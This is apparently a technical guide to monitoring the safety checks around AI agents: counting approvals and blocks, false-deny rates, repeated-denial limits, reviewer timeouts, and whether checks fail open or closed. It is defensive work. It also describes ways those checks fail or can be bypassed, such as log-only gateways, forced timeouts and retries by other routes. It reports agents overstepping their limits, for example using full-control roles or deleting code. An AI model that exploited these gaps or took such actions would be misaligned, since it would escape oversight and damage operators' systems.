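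Counting how many actions each rule allows is a useful supplement to coverage. If a single rule accounts for 6,000 of the cost-cutting agent's 9,150 automatic approvals, someone should read that rule and a sample of the actions it allowed.

### Approved actions that never ran and rejected actions that did

Log matching can also show whether the software carried out the decisions it recorded. An approval without a matching change may mean the action failed or got lost, and a rejection followed by the change means the check did not stop the action. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested for both problems in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*. They judged each case by the resulting state of the system, such as whether an order was canceled, not by what the agent reported.

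GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 each faced 100 situations in a simulated online shop, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions, but left 7 of the 300 approved ones unfinished. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol canceled one order and then asked again about a second that the user had already approved. Some of the seven were defensible, such as when the model found a price difference and asked for confirmation. In a larger set of 3,300 runs with approvals only, 68 (about 2 percent) remained unfinished.

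The software that runs the agents caused larger losses. CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, recorded approvals correctly but lost 336 of 672 approved actions because it failed to resume them after a pause. All 672 rejections held. After the researchers repaired the code that resumes paused work, all 672 approved actions went through. In Google's Agent Development Kit, one of two approved cancellations disappeared when both approvals arrived in a single reply. This happened in all three tasks that the researchers tried with each model, and never when the approvals arrived separately.

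The researchers built the tests around 42 proposed actions and repeated them under conditions meant to expose faults in pausing and resuming, so the CrewAI figure does not mean that half of all approvals get lost in practice. The result does show that an approval in the log is poor evidence that the action was carried out. A lost action is itself a safety problem if it would have cancelled a dangerous change.

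Deng and colleagues then examined public workflows for n8n, a tool that connects applications into automatic sequences. They selected 100 with an approval step they could interpret, and 59 of these were suitable for comparing an approval with a rejection. Four of the 59 carried out the protected action after a person chose "Reject." Three did not check the person's answer before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video for production or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path but then set the item's status to "Approved." The tests intercepted these actions, so nothing reached a real customer.

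Four out of 59 is 6.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 16.2 percent), but the sample was not random, so the rate among all n8n workflows could be quite different. All four workflows would have passed an inspection that only checked for an approval step. An operator can test for this fault by rejecting a harmless action and then checking the production system to see whether it happened anyway.

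Log matching would miss actions taken on an approval that is no longer valid, because the log would still contain a matching approval. In tests with Agno, another toolkit, a person approved a bank transfer on the condition that a certain reserve remained in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the transfer still went ahead in all four such tests with each model. Transfers also went ahead after the person withdrew the approval in a later message, because the software acted on the stored approval before it processed the new text. To catch these failures, the decision record needs to include any conditions on the approval and the time of any withdrawal, and the software has to check both immediately before it acts.

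### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Some companies will be legally required to keep these records. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, deployers (organizations that use an AI system in their work) of high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatically generated logs, as far as they control them, for at least six months.

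The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The list includes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, but probably not an agent that shrinks an ordinary company's idle servers.

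Default retention periods may be shorter than the six-month minimum. Claude Code deletes session transcripts from the user's machine after 30 days unless someone changes the setting, and CloudTrail's built-in event history covers only 90 days. A deployer that relied on these records as its logs for a high-risk system would have to export them to longer-term storage.

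## Counting blocked actions

In the example week, the guardrail blocked 50 of the cost-cutting agent's actions and the AI reviewer denied another 15. Whether those 65 blocks are good or bad depends on what they stopped. The total also depends on what the company decides to count.

### What counts as a block

A blocked action is one that the agent attempted and a safety check stopped. Other events also leave the production system unchanged, and the company should count them separately. Take the agent's attempt to delete a database:

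| What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|
| A rule or the AI reviewer denied the deletion | Block |
| An engineer rejected the deletion | Block, but on its own line |
| The checks allowed it, but the database service returned an error | Tool error |
| The agent's model declined to attempt it | Refusal |
| The AI reviewer timed out, and the check failed closed | Missing verdict |

Human rejections should be counted separately because people see only the actions that the AI reviewer escalates. If the AI reviewer escalates more actions, people will probably reject more, even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The total of 65 therefore excludes the four actions that engineers rejected.

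Tool errors can look like blocks. Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service, compares an agent's tool calls with a company's rules. According to AWS's *Errors*, the service returns status code 403 both when the rules deny a request and when the caller lacks permission for an operation. Only the name of the error differs, so a company that counts 403 codes will count permission errors as blocks.

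Some dashboards make the opposite mistake and count blocks as errors. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access control system for agents, treats denials as a normal part of an agent's work, since agents explore options they have no permission to use. Counting these denials as errors makes a tool look unreliable when its guardrail is working, and an engineer may loosen the rule to lower the error rate.

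Refusals usually leave no decision record, because the agent never makes the tool call. A company that switches to a model that refuses more often may therefore see fewer blocks without any change in its checks. The AI provider's safety filters can also end a run. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents under three levels of security restrictions and found that these filters intervened in 98 trials, ending 73 of them. They recorded these interventions separately from blocks, because the filters respond to the content of a request and not to the restrictions under test.

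### Retries and denominators

Agents often repeat an action after a block. In tests of a guardrail for tool-using agents, *LEANGUARD* (2026) found that the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. When the guardrail explained which requirement was missing, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions. Across all five models, the explanations cut blocked calls from 983 to 719. A company could reduce its blocked calls by a similar amount just by rewriting its denial messages.

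How often agents retry also depends on the kind of block. Under the strictest restrictions in Davidovich and colleagues' tests, trials that ran into the network limits averaged 10.5 network denials each, while trials that ran into the limits on administrator powers averaged 1.4 denials of those powers. Network denials made up 90.5 percent of all blocks, but denials of administrator powers affected slightly more tasks (60, compared with 55). Five of the 88 tasks accounted for half of all blocks.

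Each denied operation counted once, even if it produced several error messages or appeared in two logs. About a third of the trials were excluded because their logs were incomplete, and a log that breaks off can show that a block happened but can't rule one out.

Suppose that 30 of the cost-cutting agent's 65 blocks come from a rule against changing any server with "prod" in its name. The agent tried to shrink six such servers, five times each. If it attempted each of the other 35 blocked actions only once, the company has 65 blocked attempts but 41 distinct blocked actions. Suppose also that the week's 10,000 actions belonged to 500 tasks, 25 of which had at least one action blocked.

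| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts among all proposed actions | 65 of 10,000 | 0.65% |
| Denials among actions the AI reviewer received | 15 of 800 | 1.9% |
| Tasks with at least one block | 25 of 500 | 5% |

The first row is the simplest block rate, but it would halve if the agent started making twice as many harmless changes to test servers. The second is a better measure of how strict the AI reviewer is. The third best shows how much of the agent's work the checks disrupt, and retries do not inflate it.

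*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where Codex can work without review. An AI reviewer judged the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer thus denied about 1 percent of the actions it reviewed, or 0.07 percent of all actions.

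The snapshot also records what each denial led to, which a block count alone does not show. In manual mode, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

### Precision and the false-deny rate

Suppose engineers examine all 65 blocks and conclude that 9 stopped real harm and 56 were mistakes. Precision is the share of blocks that were correct, which here is 9 out of 65, or 14 percent.

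The false-deny rate is the share of acceptable actions that a check blocks. Nine of the week's 10,000 actions were harmful, and the checks blocked 56 of the other 9,991, or about 0.6 percent. If the checks also missed a few dozen dangerous actions, the rate would be only slightly higher.

So six out of seven blocks were mistakes, yet the checks blocked fewer than one in a hundred acceptable actions. Both are possible because harmful proposals are rare. Let *h* be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful actions that the checks catch, and *f* the false-deny rate. Then

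precision = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

When *h* is very small, even a low false-deny rate produces more mistaken blocks than correct ones.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports false-deny rates, which it calls false-positive rates, for the AI reviewer in Claude Code. The reviewer's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, biased toward blocking, and its second stage reasons about the actions the first one flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the false-positive rate was 8.5 percent for the first stage alone and 0.4 percent for the two stages together. Adding the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so the current rates may differ.

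If one action in 1,000 were harmful and the reviewer caught every one, these rates would give a precision of about 1 percent for the first stage and 20 percent for both stages together. If one action in 100 were harmful, the combined precision would rise to 72 percent, even though the reviewer had not improved. A company that sees precision rise should therefore check whether its agent has started proposing more harmful actions.

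*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines the "false-deny rate" as the fraction of actions that the checks stop but should have permitted. This could mean a fraction of blocked actions or of all actions. In the example week, the rate is 86 percent if measured against blocked actions and about 0.6 percent if measured against all actions, so any published rate should come with its denominator.

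Trębacz and colleagues estimated how often Codex's AI reviewer wrongly blocks actions by running it on actions that users had approved. It approved 99.1 percent of them. If the users were always right, its false-deny rate on those actions was 0.9 percent. But users sometimes approve actions they shouldn't, so some of the denials may have been correct.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the AI reviewer denied at least one action in about 10 percent of the payroll company Gusto's Claude Code session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work" without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure is weak evidence for that, because mistaken denials alone could produce it. At a false-deny rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 acceptable actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one mistaken denial. One Gusto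 engineer said that the reviewer's denials made sense whenever it stopped him, which is more informative but is only one person's experience.

### Labeling a sample of blocks

To calculate precision, someone has to decide which blocks were mistakes. This is difficult because a block can follow the rule without preventing any harm. Suppose the rule on payment records worked as written and blocked 12 deletions of backups during the week. Four would have destroyed the only copy, but the other eight would have removed duplicates that the finance team was happy to lose.

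It helps to give each block two labels, one for whether the check followed its instructions and one for whether the action was acceptable. If the check followed its instructions but the action was acceptable, the company needs a better rule. If the check misread its instructions, the company needs to repair or replace it. Precision and the false-deny rate use the second label, so the eight duplicates count as mistakes.

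The company in the example can label all 65 blocks. A company with thousands of blocks should take a random sample of the distinct actions each rule blocked, because a random sample of attempts might consist mostly of one agent retrying the same call. It should then weight each rule's results by the number of blocks the rule produced.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of written security instructions for coding agents, is a good model for the labeling. Two people labeled 180 items without seeing each other's answers or those of the software under test. The researchers measured how often the two agreed and settled the disagreements before scoring the software. On the main question, the two agreed on 111 of the 115 items that both considered relevant to security. If two engineers agree much less often than that about blocked actions, the company should clarify its definition of an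 acceptable action before it calculates anything.

Hiding the checks' decisions is difficult when every action in the sample was blocked. Including some actions that the checks allowed solves this, and may also reveal dangerous actions that they missed.

Labelers need to see exactly what the agent attempted. In most sessions, Claude Code gives only the fixed reason "Blocked by classifier," and its list of recent denials describes a shell command in the agent's own words. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* recommends a script called a `PermissionDenied` hook, which receives the exact input of each call that the AI reviewer denied.

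Precision estimates from small samples are very uncertain. If the 65 blocks are typical of the checks' long-run behavior, the 9 correct ones give a 95 percent confidence interval for precision of about 7 to 24 percent. With 400 labeled blocks and the same precision, the interval would be about 11 to 18 percent. Both calculations assume that the blocks are independent. The true uncertainty is larger when some blocks are retries of the same action.

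### Breakdowns by rule, tool, severity and version

The total of 65 doesn't show which checks cause the mistakes. A breakdown by rule does:

| Rule or reviewer | Blocks | Stopped real harm | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes to servers with "prod" in the name | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| No deletion of payment records | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| No purchase above the spending limit | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| AI reviewer | 15 | 4 | 11 |
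| **Total** | **65** | **9** | **56** |

The "prod" rule causes more than half of the mistakes. The six servers are test machines for the company's product catalog, with names such as "products-test." If the rule had applied only to production servers, precision would have been 26 percent and the false-deny rate 0.3 percent.

The company should narrow the rule rather than delete it, because the next server the agent tries to shrink might run the checkout page. The 30 blocks involved only six distinct servers, and six harmless cases are still consistent with up to 39 percent of the rule's blocks being correct.

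A breakdown by tool can reveal problems that cause blocks under several rules. If most blocks involve the tool that deletes storage, for example, the agent may have misleading instructions about that tool. A breakdown by agent version shows whether the block rate changed when the company updated the model or its instructions.

Severity matters because one correct block can outweigh hundreds of mistaken ones. Anthropic describes three actions that its AI reviewer stopped inside the company. In the first, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the second, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs applications) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried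 to use a role with full control of the account.

Anthropic chose these examples to promote the feature, so they show what the reviewer can stop but not how often it does. Still, if a mistaken block makes the agent retry once, a company could accept thousands of them to avoid losing those training jobs.

For a separate analysis of finished sessions, Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10. A 0 was a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, a 7 was damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company. A company could grade each blocked action on the same scale by the harm it would have done, and then report, for example, how many were graded 7 or higher.

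### Why the count rises or falls

The number of blocks depends on the rules as much as on the agent. Davidovich and colleagues gave the same agents the same tasks at each level of restriction. They recorded no blocked actions with the restrictions off, 482 when the agents lost administrator powers, and 5,800 when network and file limits also applied.

A rise may mean that the agent has got worse, that someone is attacking it, that it has new work, or that a rule is too broad. A fall may mean that the agent has improved or that a check has stopped working. The following observations help to separate explanations that are easy to confuse:

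| Possible explanations | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|
| Worse agent or new workload | Give the old and new agent versions the same set of old tasks in a test environment. Only a worse agent produces more blocks. |
| Worse agent or attack | Look at what the agent read just before the blocked actions. In an attack, they tend to follow the same web page, file or message. |
| New workload or over-broad rule | Run the new rules on last month's proposed actions. Only an over-broad rule blocks many that were acceptable. |
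| Attack or over-broad rule | Label a sample. An attack produces harmful proposals unrelated to the task, while an over-broad rule stops ordinary work. |
| Better agent or dead check | Run a seeded test. A working check still blocks it. |

Two explanations can be true at once. If a new version of the agent arrives in the same week as a new kind of work, the company has to run both comparisons.

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of publicly reported coding-agent incidents, describes one check that didn't work and another that was too broad. In Google's Gemini CLI, 14 rules against certain commands appeared as active, yet the agent twice deleted a local branch of the user's code. In Codex Desktop, a user had authorized deleting specific cache folders and files, but the software rejected the commands with no explanation beyond "blocked by policy." A count of blocked actions would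 have shown few for the first check and many for the second.

The Gemini case also shows why checking the settings is not enough. Before each trial, Davidovich and colleagues tried some operations that the restrictions should block and others that they should permit. If any gave the wrong result, they discarded that attempt at the trial and started again. An operator can run the same kind of check with a seeded test and a harmless permitted action, especially after an alert that blocks have fallen to zero.

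### Limits on repeated denials

Claude Code's limits on repeated denials are three in a row or 20 in total, while Codex's are three in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. These limits can give an operator a clue to why actions were blocked. The two products reset their counts differently.

In Claude Code, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials. The total number of denials keeps accumulating through the session until it reaches 20. After Claude Code goes back to asking the user, AI review resumes once the user approves an action. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says customers can't change the limits on these counts.

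Codex counts denials within a single turn, the work it does in response to one message. OpenAI says any result other than a denial resets the consecutive count. Codex issues a warning when it interrupts a turn.

Many production agents run unattended. If a non-interactive Claude Code session can't ask for approval, reaching a limit no longer stops it. The denied action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. Claude Code originally terminated such sessions at that point, so a company that relied on that as a warning now needs to count the denials itself.

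Three denials in a row almost certainly have a common cause. At a false-deny rate of 0.4 percent, the chance that the reviewer wrongly denies three particular actions in a row through unrelated mistakes is about one in 16 million. The agent may be trying different routes to something it shouldn't do, or the reviewer may keep misjudging the same harmless operation. Anthropic says the usual cause is a reviewer that lacks information about the company's infrastructure.

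Reaching the 20-denial limit is weaker evidence of a problem, since a very long session can reach it through the reviewer's mistaken denials alone. At the same false-deny rate, that would take about 5,000 acceptable actions on average. The limits can also miss a persistent agent. If the AI reviewer denied every sixth action in a Codex turn, the turn would reach neither limit, because any 50 consecutive reviews would contain at most nine denials.

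When an agent reaches a limit, the operator should read the denied actions. If they all involve one legitimate destination, such as the company's own storage, Anthropic recommends adding it to the list of infrastructure that the reviewer trusts. If the agent tried a deletion through the command line, then through a script, then through another tool, the operator should stop the task and find out why. OpenAI advises companies using Codex to adjust the sandbox if too many routine actions need review, rather than teach the reviewer to approve them. It recommends narrow exceptions because broad ones can remove the boundary.

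### Overrides

Users can overrule some denials, and each time they do, they roughly label the denial as a mistake. In Codex, a user can approve a recently denied action for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the AI reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again. In Claude Code, a user can mark an action in the list of recent denials for another attempt.

If users override 6 of the AI reviewer's 15 denials, those six are good candidates for mistakes. Some of the other nine may also be mistakes, because users don't notice every denial and have no reason to look back if the agent finds another route. An override doesn't prove that the reviewer was wrong, since the user may not understand the risk. Trębacz and colleagues list user overrides among the measures that OpenAI tracks in production, alongside approval and rejection rates and the commands that most often need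 review.

### Testing a rule in log-only mode

A company can estimate how many actions a new rule will block before enforcing it. Policy in AgentCore has a log-only mode for this purpose. Policy became generally available on March 3, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS calls each rule a policy and a collection of them a policy engine, which evaluates the tool calls that pass through a gateway.

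Suppose the example company uses this service and wants to forbid deleting any database that has no backup from the past 24 hours. It first creates the policy with its enforcement mode set to `LOG_ONLY`. Only policies set to `ACTIVE` affect the engine's decisions.

After a week, the company checks two metrics described in AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. `LogOnlyMatches`, the number of requests to which the new policy applied, is 48. `LogOnlyDecisionFlips`, the number of requests where the policy would have changed the decision, is 36, because an active policy already denied the other 12. A third metric, `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete`, shows whether the engine failed to finish some log-only evaluations. If so, the other two counts may be too low.

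Engineers then label the 36 flips. Thirty involved test databases that a script rebuilds every night, so the engineers add an exception for those. The other six involved databases that held the only copy of their data, and the agent deleted all six because a log-only policy records actions without blocking them. When testing a rule against irreversible damage, the company would do better to send matching actions to a person.

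AWS describes a sustained zero in the flips metric as a sign that enforcing the policy will not block current traffic. Zero flips is reassuring for a policy aimed at rare events, but a misspelled policy that never matches anything produces the same result. Deliberately sending a request that the policy should block can distinguish the two cases. Blocks after enforcement may also outnumber flips, because an agent may retry a blocked action but has no reason to retry one that went through.

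Some AWS policies block a request when a model's score for it, such as the likelihood that it contains violent content, exceeds a threshold. Log-only mode records the scores, so the company can use its own traffic to choose the threshold. If the company has no labeled examples, AWS suggests sampling requests with high, low and middle scores, such as 0.8 to 1.0, 0 to 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.7. With a threshold of 0.7, the company should also sample requests that score between 0.7 and 0.8, because a slightly higher threshold would allow them.

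When the engineers are satisfied, they change the policy's mode to `ACTIVE`, which takes effect within a few seconds. If the policy causes trouble, they can return it to log-only mode without deleting it.

A separate setting, also called `LOG_ONLY`, is far more dangerous to change by mistake. It applies to the connection between the engine and a gateway, and it stops enforcement of every policy in the engine, including those marked `ACTIVE`. The engine still computes and logs its decisions, so a chart of denials could look normal while the gateway lets every one of those actions through.

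The list of policies shows each policy's mode but not the engine's, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The dashboard in AWS's *Gateway details* shows the enforcement mode beside each engine's counts of allowed and denied requests, and an operator should read the two together. Comparing the decision log with CloudTrail would also expose the fault, because CloudTrail would show the denied deletions as completed. A quicker test is to try deleting a dummy database through the gateway. If the engine logs a denial but the database is deleted anyway, the gateway is not enforcing its rules.

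## Reviewer latency and reviews without a verdict

A gateway that logs denials without enforcing them still produces verdicts, but other checks return theirs late or not at all. The agent has to wait for each verdict, and if none arrives, the software must either run the action or stop it without one.

Reviewer latency is the time between requesting a verdict from an AI reviewer and receiving it. In the example week, the cost-cutting agent's software requested 800 verdicts and received 795. The company needs to know how long the agent waited for those 795 verdicts and what happened to the five actions that received none.

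Guardrails rarely keep an agent waiting. Tallam timed a small rule engine over 20,000 decisions with a policy of 32 clauses. The average decision took between 5 and 15 microseconds, and 99 percent took less than 20. The test simulated the networks and databases around the engine, so a real check would take longer. An AI reviewer has to read a transcript and write an answer, which can take several seconds.

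### Slow reviews and the median

The median is the 50th percentile, so half of all reviews can become much slower without changing it. Suppose that in another week with 800 reviews, 780 take an average of 4 seconds and at most 10. The other 20 involve very long transcripts and take 25 seconds each. The median is 3 seconds, the 95th percentile is 8 and the 99th is 25. The slow reviews show up only in the 99th percentile because they make up 2.5 percent of the total. If 10 percent were slow, they would also show up in the 95th, but still not in the median.

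A few slow reviews can delay many tasks. If slow reviews occur independently, a task with 20 reviews has a 64 percent chance of including at least one slower than the 95th percentile.

Slow reviews are also likely late in long sessions, when the reviewer has more to read. Codex used to resend the entire conversation to its reviewer for each follow-up review, according to *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026). Since April 2026 it has sent only the new items, except that the reviewer gets a full transcript again after the software condenses the conversation or rolls it back. An operator who sees occasional latency spikes could check whether they follow these events.

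High percentiles are unreliable when there are few reviews. At 800 reviews a week, the 99th percentile depends on the eight slowest reviews. On a single day, with about 114 reviews, it depends on only the slowest one or two. A company of this size could track the 95th percentile daily and the 99th weekly.

Monitoring software can blur latencies further because it often stores them as a histogram, which counts how many reviews fall into each range of times. According to Kubernetes, a wide range can make a request that takes one microsecond indistinguishable from one that takes four milliseconds. For an AI reviewer, a single range from 10 to 30 seconds would not show whether the slowest reviews take 11 seconds or are close to a 30-second limit.

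### How timeouts distort the average

A timeout is the longest the software will wait for an answer. Suppose the company's timeout is 30 seconds, and the following week the AI provider's service slows down. The 20 reviews with long transcripts now take 40 seconds each, so the software stops waiting before any of them finish.

| Measure | First week | Second week, answered reviews only | Second week, all reviews |
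|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.5 s | 4.0 s | At least 4.65 s |
| Median | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| 95th percentile | 8 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| 99th percentile | 25 s | 9 s | More than 30 s |
| Missing verdicts | 0 | Not counted | 20 |

The reviewer got slower, but the average over answered reviews improved, because the slowest reviews no longer count. The 99th percentile improved even more.

The company should count each timeout as a missing verdict and include it in the percentiles as "more than 30 seconds." The 95th percentile is still exact, since fewer than 5 percent of reviews timed out. The average is only a lower limit, because nobody knows how long the unfinished reviews would have taken.

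Shortening the timeout produces the same false improvement. With a 10-second timeout, the 20 slow reviews in the first week would also have ended without verdicts, and the average would have been 4 seconds. A latency chart should therefore show the number of missing verdicts and mark each change to the timeout.

### Added latency as a fraction of the action's time

Tallam proposes measuring the time that checks add as a percentage of the action's own time, because the same delay matters more for a short action than for a long one. The action's own time is the time the agent's model takes to produce the request plus the time the tool takes to respond. A four-second review adds 200 percent to an action that takes two seconds, but only 0.7 percent to a database restore that takes ten minutes.

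In the first week above, the 800 reviews take about an hour in total, or about 4.5 seconds each. If the agent's actions take 9 seconds on average without review, a reviewed action takes about 50 percent longer. Averaged over all 10,000 actions, the increase is only about 4 percent, because rules decide most actions almost instantly. The 50 percent figure is more useful for deciding whether the AI reviewer is too slow, and the 4 percent figure for estimating how much the checks slow the agent overall.

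The choice of denominator matters even more in an illustrative trace from Kubernetes' proposal for agent gateways. A permission check takes 15 of the 17 milliseconds the gateway spends on a request, or 88 percent. The check's time is equal to about 4 percent of the 342 milliseconds taken by the agent's model call.

The fraction can also fall because the agent's model has become slower, so operators should record the added seconds as well.

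Trębacz and colleagues list added latency among the measures that OpenAI tracks in production, but they give no figure for it. A high approval rate doesn't show that a reviewer's latency is wasted, because even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything when harmful proposals are rare. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong*, a guide to Codex's AI reviewer, nevertheless suggests that a reviewer that approves more than 99 percent of requests is adding latency without value. OpenAI's own reviewer would fail that test, since it approved 713 of the 720 actions in the company's snapshot.

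### Why reviews end without a verdict

The five missing verdicts in the example week are 0.6 percent of the 800 reviews. Three reviews timed out, one hit a service error and one returned an unreadable answer. Overload and partial evaluation are two other common causes. Each cause needs its own counter because each calls for a different response:

| Cause | What happened | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
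| Timeout | No answer arrived within the limit | Check transcript lengths and the provider's speed |
| Service error | The reviewer's service failed or the network broke | Check the service's status and recent changes |
| Overload | The service refused the request because it had too many | Slow down the agent or buy more capacity |
| Unreadable answer | The reviewer replied, but not in the required format | Read the reply and check for a model or prompt change |
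| Partial evaluation | Some rules ran and others did not | Find the rule that failed |

Retrying often works after a brief network fault, but during an overload it adds to the load. If something in the transcript causes an unreadable answer, every retry may produce another one. Partial evaluation is the easiest failure to overlook, because the engine may report no violations after checking only 28 of 30 rules. AgentCore's count of incomplete log-only evaluations covers one version of this problem.

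A single error message can also have several causes. Codex sometimes reported that a review had "completed without an assessment payload," meaning the reviewer had finished but returned no decision. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* traces an early case to an error in Microsoft Azure's interface to the model. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* also lists transcripts that are too long for the reviewer, answers cut off partway and network interruptions. It adds that when a review returns no decision, Codex by default denies the action and rates it high-risk. A company's count of high-risk proposals would therefore include some actions that no reviewer had assessed.

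If the software crashes during a review, it may record neither a verdict nor an error. Codex sends one event when a review starts and another when it finishes, and since April 2026 both have carried an identifier unique to that review. A start event with no matching finish event means the verdict is missing, even if the log shows no error. Codex previously identified reviews by the tool call under review, which made them hard to count because one shell command could trigger several reviews with the same identifier, and reviews of network access had no identifier.

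When only a few verdicts are missing, their timing helps to explain why. Five in one week are consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.5 percent, so a rise to eight the following week would be weak evidence of a real change. But five in a row within an hour probably indicate an outage, even if the weekly rate looks normal.

### Codex timeouts that looked like denials

Until April 2026, Codex users could not distinguish a timeout from a denial in the terminal display, according to *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong*. A slow network produced the same message as a policy violation, so operators could waste time adjusting their policies. OpenAI then gave timeouts separate entries in the display and separate instructions to the agent.

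After a denial, OpenAI's Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. If the agent received that instruction after a timeout, it might abandon legitimate work. Codex avoids this by sending a separate message after a timeout, but the action still needs a verdict before it runs.

Separating timeouts from denials also affects comparisons with historical data. A company that had counted timeouts as denials would see its denial rate fall after the update, even if the reviewer's judgments stayed the same.

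Timeouts may also affect Codex's limit on repeated denials. If a timeout resets the count of consecutive denials, as an approval does, an agent that gets two denials, a timeout and two more denials would not reach the limit. An unreliable reviewer could therefore let a persistent agent continue for longer.

### How Kubernetes handles a check that doesn't answer

Kubernetes provides a well-documented example of failing open and failing closed. Before its central server stores a change, such as a new application or a deletion, it can send the request to an admission webhook, an outside service that checks or modifies the request. Validating webhooks, which enforce rules, answer with `allowed: true` or `allowed: false`.

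According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the operator can set the server to wait between 1 and 30 seconds for that answer, and the default is 10. If the webhook returns an error or does not answer in time, the `failurePolicy` setting determines whether the server rejects the request (`Fail`, the default) or lets it continue (`Ignore`).

These limits suit ordinary software, which typically answers in milliseconds. If a company put an AI reviewer behind a webhook and the reviewer's 95th-percentile latency was 10 seconds, about 40 of the week's 800 reviews would exceed the default timeout and end without a verdict.

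When the policy is `Fail`, Kubernetes counts the resulting rejections in `apiserver_admission_webhook_rejection_count`. A label on this metric separates rejections caused by a failed call (`calling_webhook_error`) from rejections by a working webhook (`no_error`). In the documentation's sample, one working webhook has rejected 13 requests and two others have each caused one rejection by failing, so a chart that ignored the label would show 15 rejections.

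The label `calling_webhook_error` covers more than one cause of failure. Of the two failed webhooks in the sample, one timed out and the other returned an invalid answer, but both have this label. An operator would need the server's logs or the webhook's own records to tell the two causes apart.

When the policy is `Ignore`, `apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count` counts the requests let through after a webhook failure. Kubernetes lists only two labels for it, the webhook's name and type, so unlike the rejection metric, it does not show whether a request was to create, update or delete something. An operator who sees the count rise by five has to search the logs to find out whether any of those requests were deletions. The metric is also in "alpha", so a later version of Kubernetes may change or remove it, which could break existing dashboards.

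Operators should chart rejections due to errors and the fail-open count together. If someone changes `failurePolicy` from `Fail` to `Ignore` during an outage, these rejections drop to zero, which looks like a recovery. Only the fail-open count would show that requests are now going through unchecked.

Neither metric covers every request that bypasses a webhook. Operators can write match conditions that determine which requests are sent to a webhook, and if Kubernetes hits an error while evaluating a condition, it doesn't call the webhook. Kubernetes counts these errors separately, along with the requests that the conditions deliberately exclude. The second count matters if a condition exempts certain users in an emergency, because their changes skip the check without any failure.

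The failure setting may not work as expected. A customer reported to Red Hat, whose OpenShift product is built on Kubernetes, that a webhook set to `Ignore` did not ignore timeouts. That fault blocked requests that should have gone through. In a safety check, the opposite fault would be more dangerous because it would let through requests that should be blocked. A company can test the setting by stopping the check in a test environment and then attempting an action.

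### Failing open or failing closed

In the example week, the AI reviewer judged 795 actions, correctly stopping 4 harmful ones, and gave no verdict on another 5. Actions without a verdict all run if the reviewer fails open and all stop if it fails closed. At 5 a week, there would be 260 of them a year. If they resemble the actions it judged, failing open would let through about 1.3 harmful actions a year that the reviewer would have denied. Failing closed would stop all 260, or about 200 for each harmful one.

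Failing closed would hardly be worthwhile if all 260 actions shrank idle test servers, because someone could quickly reverse a mistake. But if the actions deleted databases without backups, avoiding one serious loss would easily justify 200 delays.

The estimate is probably too favorable to failing open. If long transcripts cause timeouts, the missing verdicts come disproportionately from long, complicated sessions. An attacker might also be able to cause a timeout by planting a huge file for the agent to read. This would bypass the reviewer if the check fails open, but would only stop the agent from working if it fails closed.

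The strongest argument for failing open comes from systems that check everyone's changes. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* argues that most Kubernetes policy checks should fail open, because skipping a check during a rare outage is better than freezing every change to the system. A check that fails closed can also prevent its own repair. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* gives the example of two webhooks that check each other's programs, so that if both stop at once, neither can start again.

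This argument is weaker for a check that applies only to an AI agent. If the cost-cutting agent's reviewer fails closed, the agent stops making changes that need review and the company loses some savings, but engineers can still do their work and repair the reviewer. The argument is stronger when the agent's job is to repair outages, especially if the same outage has disabled its reviewer. In that case, a person needs a way to make the repair without the agent.

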